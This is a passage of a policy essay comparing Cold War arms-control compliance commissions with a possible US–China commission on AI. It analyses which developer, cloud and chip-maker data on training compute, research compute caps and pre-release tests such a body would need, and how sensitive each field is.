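# Private AI Developers in State-to-State Compliance Commissions: Disclosure, Company Experts and Confidentiality

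## Compliance commissions and what changes when companies hold the evidence

A compliance commission is a standing body in which the parties to an arms control agreement meet in private to exchange data and settle questions about compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 and included a similar body in each of their later main nuclear treaties. Those commissions dealt with missiles and launchers, which governments owned and could count themselves. An agreement on artificial intelligence would depend on facts held mostly by private companies, such as what systems they are building, how large those systems are and whose machines they run on. No AI commission of this kind is known to exist, so the Cold War bodies are the natural place to start.

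### The Standing Consultative Commission

The commission dealt with questions about two agreements from May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement, its companion from the SALT I talks, limited launchers of offensive missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Each side monitored the other with what the agreements call national technical means, chiefly its own satellites and other sensors. When these detected something that looked wrong but might have an innocent explanation, either side could ask about it in the commission.

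Under the US and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), each government sent a commissioner and a deputy commissioner to the Standing Consultative Commission, with "such staff as it deems necessary". The commission was to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) gives the fullest account of how the commission worked. It records a secret hearing from September 1979, which the senators asked the administration to declassify and then published. The witnesses were Robert Buchheim, the serving US commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, a former one. The commission was then in its sixteenth session. Sessions customarily began with each side handing over the notifications required by the agreed procedures for dismantling, destroying and replacing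 weapons. Full meetings followed, then smaller ones between the commissioners and their deputies, and working groups that drafted texts. Buchheim told the senators that each government could decide how many advisers to bring, and from which fields and agencies. He was evidently thinking of officials, but the memorandum's wording would also have allowed a company engineer.

The commissioners acted on instructions from their governments. In the CIA's *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*, a declassified record of one exchange, the two sides negotiate over a single paragraph until Graybeal accepts the Soviet wording with small changes. General Ustinov then says that Moscow has told him to initial the dismantling procedures in Geneva so that the two governments can sign them at the coming summit.

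Of the commission's jobs, the one senators cared about was raising compliance questions. A compliance question is a formal request that the other party explain conduct that may breach the agreement. An American question began with an intelligence finding and went through a review across the executive branch before it reached the Soviets. Graybeal counted eight that the United States had raised under SALT I. One was whether the Soviets had tested the radar of the SA-5, an air-defence missile, in a missile-defence role. Another was about new silos that might have held missiles and were described in the discussions as launch control facilities. The Soviets also raised questions, but Graybeal thought only one was legitimate. It was about shelters that the Americans had placed over their Minuteman silos.

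Paragraph 8 of the Standing Consultative Commission's regulations, which the commissioners signed in May 1973, required that its proceedings "be conducted in private", and publication needed the express consent of both commissioners. Buchheim defended the rule by saying it had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct". Graybeal said privacy let a government raise an ambiguous event and have it cleared up before outsiders concluded that the other side had broken the treaty. He added that the Americans had managed to raise sensitive matters without revealing how they knew about them. Both men had led the American side of the commission and were testifying while the Senate considered a further treaty, SALT II, so their good opinion of the commission is not neutral. But they based it on actual cases, which the senators could check against a classified history of every question raised there.

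Graybeal said the rule had limits. During the negotiation of paragraph 8, which he called very controversial, the American side had made clear that no commissioner could stop the US government from publishing if it judged that doing so served the national interest. By 1979 the government had never done so. The administration also told several committees of Congress about any specific understanding that the commission reached. The press received only an agreed announcement when a session opened and another when it closed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports a later example, a short American statement, after two months of talks in the spring of 1985, that the two sides had signed two common understandings.

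Paragraph 8 dealt with publication. It did not restrict either government's domestic use of what it had heard, and in the 1970s there was little reason to want such a restriction.

### Three successors, and the end of New START

Later treaties kept commission discussions confidential but changed the evidence brought to them. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, brought in inspectors. Its Special Verification Commission consisted of a representative and a deputy from each side, with advisers and experts "as necessary", according to the US inspection agency's history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The commission's work was confidential, but documents recording its results were open unless both parties agreed otherwise, an arrangement that became standard.

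START I, which the two sides signed in 1991 to cut long-range nuclear arms, added deadlines. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a party with an urgent concern could demand a special session. The other side had seven days to reply, and the session could last no more than thirty days. The request could also propose a remedy, such as a visit to the site of the suspect activity, and if both sides accepted it, they could drop the session.

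The 2010 New START treaty had a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year. According to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, the commission could settle compliance questions and make technical changes to the treaty's protocol that did not affect the parties' substantive rights or duties. By this time the two sides exchanged a large amount of data, most of it routinely. The protocol, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, has separate parts for data on each side's weapons, notifications, inspections and telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The commission discussed the telemetry exchange every year, and some of its decisions are public. Its *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012), for example,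 covers the 2011 launches on which the two sides would exchange telemetry.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US negotiators of New START, calls the commission "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. But a commission is useful only while states are willing to use it. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003 (Tabirian 2016, *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*). The United States had requested the meeting during a dispute over the treaty's terms, according to Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016). The treaty ended three years later.

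New START broke down more slowly. Before the pandemic the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year. President Putin halted access in 2023, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year after it expired, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States did not reply and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day a senior US official, Thomas DiNanno, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

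The commission existed only under the treaty and lapsed with it. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement is a statement of principle, and the United States and Russia now have no nuclear arms treaty for a commission to oversee.

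### A private plant under Soviet watch

Companies hold the evidence now, but they held some in the Cold War too. American contractors designed and built most American missiles, and some of the gates that inspectors watched under the INF Treaty belonged to companies.

The treaty let each side post up to thirty resident inspectors, around the clock for up to thirteen years, outside one of the other side's plants that had made the banned missiles or their parts. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, Votkinsk was chosen because its state plant was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors could therefore X-ray the rail cars leaving the plant, and eight times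 a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

Magna was included for reciprocity. Hercules, a private company, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile at its Plant No. 1 there from 1982 until June 1987. The plant became the only US defence plant that Soviet personnel ever continuously inspected, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Hercules was still producing other rocket motors behind the new double fence, which was two miles long and nine feet high, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The official history calls the right to monitor a private industrial plant in this way ["extraordinary"].

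The company mostly had to disclose facts about its gates. The Soviets received diagrams of the perimeter and the portal roads, and photographs of the kinds of vehicle that would be leaving. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes the first team's tour on arrival, which covered the fence, the exits and the portal area. Any shipment large and heavy enough to hold the longest Pershing stage had to leave by one road, and the American side had to declare it before it got there. The inspectors could measure and weigh vehicles and patrol the fence. In practice they looked into cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. Their leader wrote a monthly factual report with a count of the large missile stages that had come out and any measurements taken.

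The treaty gave portal monitors no right to enter the plant. Hercules did not have to explain how it made its motors, open its books or account for anything too small to be a Pershing stage. If a large crate held something else, the American side had to demonstrate this, but it could choose how. The INF inspection protocol also included representatives of the facility among the official escorts, which gave the company a role at the portal, though not in Geneva. The two governments took questions that arose at the portals to the Special Verification Commission, which in December 1989 set out the answers in a detailed agreement on procedures at both plants.

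Magna was the mildest case for a company. Soviet inspectors entered General Dynamics' Plant 19 in San Diego, on four hours' notice to the company, because it had built the banned ground-launched cruise missile. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* describes three visits, two of them during production. Here too, size limits protected the company, since inspectors could view only objects within the dimensions set by the treaty. If the company declined to open a box, an American took two instant photographs of the box with a Soviet-owned camera, and the pictures went into the report. The company supplied guides, security, beds and meals, and the Pentagon reimbursed it.

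Contractors also worked on the inspecting side. At Votkinsk, Hughes Technical Services, a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft, supplied up to 23 of the 30 Americans, under the command of government officers. The arrangement lasted two decades, continuing under START I. The two governments did not agree on how to wind it up until October 2009, according to a diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009).

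Companies have hosted foreign inspectors, helped to escort them and staffed inspections abroad before. Both private plants apparently kept their secrets during inspections because inspectors could check compliance with the treaty using a tape measure.

### What AI changes

An AI model is a computer program that produces text, code or actions in response to what it receives. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine almost everything it can do. A training run sets these numbers by passing an enormous amount of data through the model in batches and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to reduce errors. Training requires compute, which means both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation done on them. Calculation is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and large training runs now take more than 10^25 of them. The developer, the company that trains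 the model, may rent its machines from a cloud provider, which buys chips from a chip maker, so the facts about a single run can be spread over several firms.

At Magna, the inspectors were confirming that a closed production line had stayed closed. Hercules had stopped making the banned motor a year before the treaty took effect, and its customer had been the US government. A limit on AI, by contrast, would apply to the product the developer sells, or to the larger model it means to sell next year. A competitor would learn something about the company's plans even from a declaration that gave only a training run's size and starting month.

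A model also has no physical dimensions for inspectors to measure. The Soviets could wave most traffic through because a van too short for a Pershing stage could not contain one, but model weights fit on a few storage drives and can leave a building through a network cable. From outside a data center, inspectors cannot tell whether its chips are training a model over the agreed limit or doing permitted work, so they need records from inside. In AI, those records can reveal valuable technology. Learning the diameter of a rocket motor did not help an inspector build one, but anyone who copies a model's weights can use them, and a description of how a developer got more out of its compute could save a rival months of work.

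Votkinsk was a state plant, and Hercules had no Soviet competitor, but American and Chinese AI developers compete with each other. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society's 2026 analysis of the US–China talks, lists intellectual property theft and distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's, among the sources of tension. Paragraph 8 kept the press and the public out of the room, but a developer would first fear the other side's delegation, whose government could pass on what it heard to companies at home. The INF inspection protocol came closer to addressing this, since it bound inspectors to silence even after they left the job. However, the inspecting government could release them from that obligation without the consent of Hercules or Washington.

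Finally, the governments would know less about AI than they did about their missiles. An American commissioner answering a question about Minuteman silos could turn to the Air Force, which owned them. The Asia Society analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals: the bodies that can test advanced models have little power, and those with power have little capacity to test. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with the leading developers under voluntary arrangements. The analysis also calls AI the first technology of such importance that private firms have driven without government incubation, though historians of technology could dispute that. Either way, a delegation that cannot answer from its own files has to ask a company or bring its experts along.

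### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have begun talks on AI that resemble the start of a commission but are not one. They had tried before, with a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. According to the Asia Society analysis, it failed because diplomats and White House generalists ran it without the institutions that understood the models or had authority over them.

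A new dialogue on AI came out of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026 and became more definite when Xi visited Washington in September. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which the administration prefers to call super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, although in earlier talks the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats. China's foreign ministry confirmed both the channel and the November date, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White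 House science adviser, immediately said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who has led much of this work, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices at their next meeting, in Shenzhen. These would cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump and Xi added the principle that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work. The principle is broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge and no easier to check. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in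 Miami.

No reported term of the dialogue or the channel gives companies a role. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, but his presence did not give him a role in the talks. Yet the most concrete item on Bessent's list is pre-release testing, which American developers do themselves or allow the government to do.

Neither arrangement is a compliance commission. The two countries have accepted no limit on models, training runs or compute, so there is nothing to declare and no breach to ask about. The incident channel more closely resembles the US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war, under which each side undertook to send the other immediate notifications. The Standing Consultative Commission took charge of that agreement a year later and in the mid-1970s negotiated a protocol to speed up the messages.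 An incident channel can therefore precede a compliance commission, but in 1972 it took two treaties that set limits to create one.

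## Deciding which company facts the commission needs

No treaty yet lists the facts that an AI commission would need from companies. One way to identify these facts is to take proposed duties and work out what a government would need to know to show that it was complying. Giving notice of large training runs, capping the compute used to make models more capable, and testing models before release are useful examples because they require quite different data.

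### From a duty to a claim to a data field

The portal at Magna shows how negotiators can turn a ban into a checkable claim, meaning a statement of fact that some obtainable record or measurement could prove false. Inspectors cannot observe a ban on a missile, so the negotiators agreed on the claim that nothing long enough to hold a Pershing stage would leave through the gate without a declaration. That claim determined which data the inspectors needed, chiefly the size and contents of large shipments.

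If a state must notify the other party of every training run above 10^26 FLOP, the commission has two things to check. The first is whether each run was as the notice describes it, which one company's records can settle. The second is whether the country had any other runs of that size. No developer can vouch for that, because it concerns every large group of chips on the country's territory. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta added, the total was probably under half. A commission that heard only from the leading developers would know nothing about the rest, so it also needs figures from cloud providers and chip makers, even if the developers are honest.

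By the same reasoning, the declaration should leave out any field that is not needed to check a claim, however much an intelligence service would like to have it.

### Notice of large training runs

One way to calculate the FLOP of a training run is from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) for each token, or word fragment, of data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reached and the time they ran. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips running for 58 days.

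The two calculations draw on different companies' records. Only the developer knows how many parameters and training tokens it used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes, training code or training duration for several of their largest systems. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer had, what type they were, where they were and how long the customer had them, though usually not what the customer did with them. Those facts are enough to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. For example, a customer that used 10 million H100-hours cannot have reached 10^26 FLOP even at full speed. The chip maker knows least about any single run, but its sales records show where large groups of chips should be.

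A notice would have to name the developer and list the total FLOP, how the developer calculated it, the dates, the sites, and the type and number of chips. It would also have to specify which stages of training the total covers. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). A company that counted only pretraining could stay under a threshold that the whole run exceeded. This could also happen if a run started from an older model's weights and the total left out the compute used to train that model.

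A rival would learn little from the chip type but quite a lot from the dates, because a start date and a chip count together suggest when the next model is due. The FLOP total becomes more revealing once the model is on sale, because anyone can then measure how good the model is, compare that with the compute, and see how efficient the developer has become. The parameter and token counts would reveal even more, because they show how the developer divided its compute between a bigger model and more data. The declaration doesn't need to include these counts to support any claim, since an inspector can test the FLOP total on site.

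### A cap on capability research

Notices of training runs leave out most research. A developer can run thousands of small experiments, each far below any threshold, and discover how to train a much better model with the same chips. A cap on the share of compute used for such experiments would cover them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for measuring that share. Under the plan, companies would report to the public, but a government could collect the same figures for a commission.

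The developer begins by logging every workload, meaning every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the chip type and the time window, and assigns the job to one of four types:

- **Research and development.** The entry names the owner and points to the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started.
- **External inference**, which means running models for customers. The entry gives the customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds back into training.
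- **Internal inference**, the company's own use of its models. The entry has similar fields and points to any research jobs that the model launched.
- **Monitoring.** The entry points to the workloads under watch.

The developer also keeps transcripts of inference, except for customers who have bought a service that retains nothing.

Next, the developer converts all chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. It sorts the work into capability and non-capability research, partly with AI and partly by hand, and counts work that serves both purposes as capability research. Capability research covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of the category. The developer estimates idle compute separately, counting spare chips,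 downtime and racks not yet in use.

The developer then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies its outside auditor could not resolve. It also describes about 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. This sample is a strong check on mislabelling. If one capability project mislabelled as non-capability took a tenth of the supposed non-capability compute, a draw of 30 would include it about 96% of the time, though readers might still miss it if its description were bland. Finally, the auditor verifies the disclosure.

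In the example without a cap, capability research takes 64% of compute, serving customers 19%, safeguard classifiers 4%, non-capability research 4%, and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. Dean and Larsen's headline figure of 66% apparently adds this 2% to the 64%. With the cap, capability research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. Because the chips keep running, the cap costs a company less than switching them off would.

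A commission would need to know a developer's total compute as well as the percentage used for capability research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A developer that grew at that pace and cut capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute would still be using more compute for that research a year later, because 20% of four times the compute is 80% of the original total.

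Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version could verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat. They estimate that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a declared 20% could actually be 26%. They worry most about unlogged research on outside computers and about capability work labelled as something else. They want each report to state that the company does neither. A cloud provider's customer records could expose the outside research, but the developer holds almost all the evidence on labelling.

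Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic has published figures for compute, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Within the part of that research and development that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they exclude work that helps both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers.

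Dean and Larsen draw the line in much the same place, and in their uncapped example non-capability research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or about 6%, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But Anthropic's percentage excludes compute used to serve customers, so nobody can use it to check a cap on total compute. The company's IPO filing provides some of the missing information. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers. If research took two thirds of the total and 94% of that was capability work, the capability share would be about 63%. This estimate is rough because it combines spending over half a year with chip-hours from one week in July, but it suggests that Dean and Larsen's starting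 point is realistic.

Two companies could also report the same activity differently. Customers can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the compute and booked only 20% of the revenue. If each company declared the compute it paid for, Anthropic's total would include this work and OpenAI's pre-2026 total would not, so Anthropic's capability share would look smaller. The agreement would need a rule for such cases, perhaps counting only compute that the developer could redirect to research.

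Drafters could avoid some of the classification by setting a minimum on compute for customers instead of a maximum on compute for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option of this sort, in which companies would have to use all their compute for inference during a temporary pause. Bills and cloud records can corroborate sales to customers, but not the purpose of an experiment. The log would still have to show which customer work feeds back into training. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would move resources from automated AI research to applications or safety work only after that research crossed a danger threshold, so a commission would also need evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

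A rival would learn something from the percentages but much more from the log. One row of Dean and Larsen's sample log shows a 96,000-chip-hour research job with the names of its training script and dataset. The sample also shows customers using the models m5 and m5-mini while staff already use "m6-preview", so anyone who saw the log would know that a successor exists.

### A test before release

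If models must be tested before release, the commission has to check that the model on sale is the one the testers examined, that they finished before it went on sale, and that the test was as hard as the parties had agreed.

A hash, a short string calculated from a file, can show whether a hosted model is the one that was tested, because it changes if any number in the file changes. The developer can declare the hash of the tested weights without revealing anything about them, and a cloud provider that hosts the model can calculate the hash of its own copy for comparison. Providers often run compressed versions whose hashes differ, so the declaration would have to list every version in service. The parties would also have to decide how large an update must be to require a new test.

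The strength of a test depends on how much compute the model may use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual compute caps changes a model's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A developer could therefore run the agreed test with little compute and truthfully report a low score. The declaration needs to include the compute allowed per task, along with the name of the test, the tester, the result, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

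Timing is harder because a developer can use a model internally for months without releasing it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, points to three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, in a chart that Anthropic published in December. The November model scored well above the company's best model on sale. A disclosure duty that began at release would not have applied to any of the three, although they were presumably already useful in Anthropic's research. Starting the duty at first internal use would solve this, but the other government would then learn of each new model before the market did.

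The developer and the testing body hold most of these data, while the host can confirm the date customers got access. A rival would gain almost nothing from a hash or a compute budget. But detailed scores show where a model is strong, and any developer that had the test questions could train its next model to pass.

### Most Claude models of 2026 were below 10^26

Any duty that begins at a FLOP threshold assumes that dangerous models need more compute than that. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a strong reason to doubt that 10^26 is the right number. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the further remark that many used "considerably less", and adds that Anthropic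 has confirmed the totals include reinforcement learning.

A commission with a threshold of 10^26 would have received no notice of most of these models. A commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that "most" still allows the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, a government relying on such notices would have been poorly informed about what Anthropic was building in 2026.

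McCandlish drew the same lesson. According to IT之家, he said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could leave out capable models, and that relying on it had already kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, but since June it has argued for 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

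If the threshold were lowered to 10^25, the H100 calculation would give 7 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for the same 58 days, which many more companies can afford. The commission would receive more notices, from firms with less experience of regulators, and could rule out fewer customers using cloud records. The new threshold would also become too high in time. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. The agreement would therefore need a way to lower the threshold without a new treaty. New START's commission could not have done this under its power to make technical changes, because a lower threshold adds to the parties' duties.

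backslashN goes further and calls the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since dangerous training may soon fit on clusters that nobody watches. That is a serious objection to treating FLOP as a measure of danger. It is weaker against using FLOP to decide who has to file a notice and take a test, which requires only that the number be low enough and that someone other than the developer can check it.

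### The dispute over training loss

OpenAI has proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

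Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity in shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the plan at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

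OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' log-perplexity on this code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. FLOP totals alone might not have revealed this acceleration, because better methods can account for part of such a change.

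But a commission could not directly compare OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's, because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,250, the first model scores 1.0 and the second 0.8. Under a rule that no model may score below 0.9, only the second company would be in breach. This is close to the actual situation, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim notes. People at OpenAI quickly replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right about the tokens, because the total loss can be divided by the number of characters instead.

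The test data are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI's test set is its own private code, which it is unlikely to give to Anthropic, let alone to a Chinese developer. A public text would be unsuitable because companies may already have trained on it. A neutral body could keep a secret test set, but it would then have to run every company's raw model on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A commission could at most compare a company's results with its own earlier results.

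Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to Pachocki, and he also objects to using loss as a limit even within one company. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives his reasons. Loss measures only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that a developer could easily worsen its loss figure without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human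 intentions.

Kaplan works for a competitor and uses his own company's scores, but OpenAI's chart supports his first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. People disagree about how easily companies could game the number. Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial.

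Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. These additional measures are closer to what governments worry about, but like loss they depend on the developer's own systems. FLOP is a weaker indicator of danger, but cloud providers and chip makers hold records that can show a reported figure is false. That is reason enough for a commission between rival states to keep FLOP as the trigger for notices and use tests to judge the models. Loss would work best as a supplementary measure, with its trend showing when the FLOP threshold has become too high.

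### Ranking the fields

Nobody has measured what a rival would gain from each field, but companies' behaviour offers some evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A month later, after OpenAI had published its loss curve, Anthropic published its own. Pachocki and McCandlish both acknowledged that their companies' disclosures had a competitive downside but judged them worthwhile. Companies may therefore accept a field more readily when their rivals have to declare it at the same time.

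They can also give different readers different amounts of detail. The paper *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that some measurements may be fit only for governments or outside auditors. In the table below, "audit only" marks fields that an auditor or inspector might need to see but the commission does not. The table lists fields from most to least needed and, within each level of need, from least to most sensitive. Some essential fields could be less precise, such as a quarter of the year instead of a date. Whether the commission should see these fields for each company or as national totals is a separate choice.

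| Field | Duty it serves | Who holds it | Need | Gain to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of each tested and released model | Test | Developer, cloud host | Essential | Almost none |
| Name of test, tester, compute allowed, safeguards on or off | Test | Developer, testing body | Essential | Low |
| Chips delivered and installed, by site | All, to detect undeclared activity | Chip maker, cloud provider | Essential | Low to moderate; outsiders already estimate totals |
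| Total compute and share in each category | Cap | Developer; cloud provider for rented chips | Essential | Moderate |
| Test result against the agreed standard | Test | Developer, testing body | Essential | Moderate; high if the scores are detailed |
| Total FLOP of a run and the stages included | Notice | Developer; cloud provider can set a ceiling | Essential | Moderate; high once the model is on sale |
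| Dates of a run, of testing and of first internal use | Notice, test | Developer; cloud provider in part | Essential | High until release |
| Chip-conversion ratios and counting method | Notice, cap | Developer | Useful | Low |
| Descriptions of sampled non-capability projects | Cap | Developer | Useful | Moderate to high |
| Loss trend on the company's own data | Review of the FLOP threshold | Developer | Useful | High |
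| Workload log with users, datasets and code references | Cap | Developer | Audit only | Very high |
| Parameter and token counts | Notice | Developer | Audit only | Very high |
| Model weights, training code and customer transcripts | None directly | Developer; cloud host for some weights | Not needed in a declaration | Extreme |

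## Obtaining the data under existing US law

Most of the essential fields in an AI declaration come from company records. A US administration that signed an agreement now would have to obtain those records under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Suppose OpenAI trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The government would need legal authority to make OpenAI report that figure. If it collected the figure for another reason, such as a study of the defence industry, it would also have to be allowed to use it to check a treaty declaration. It would then need authority to share the figure with a Chinese delegation. American disclosure laws tend to give the government strong powers to collect information, but they also tend to be vague about later use and not to cover sharing with foreign governments. Officials could therefore lawfully hold a figure that they may not be able to share in a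 commission.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

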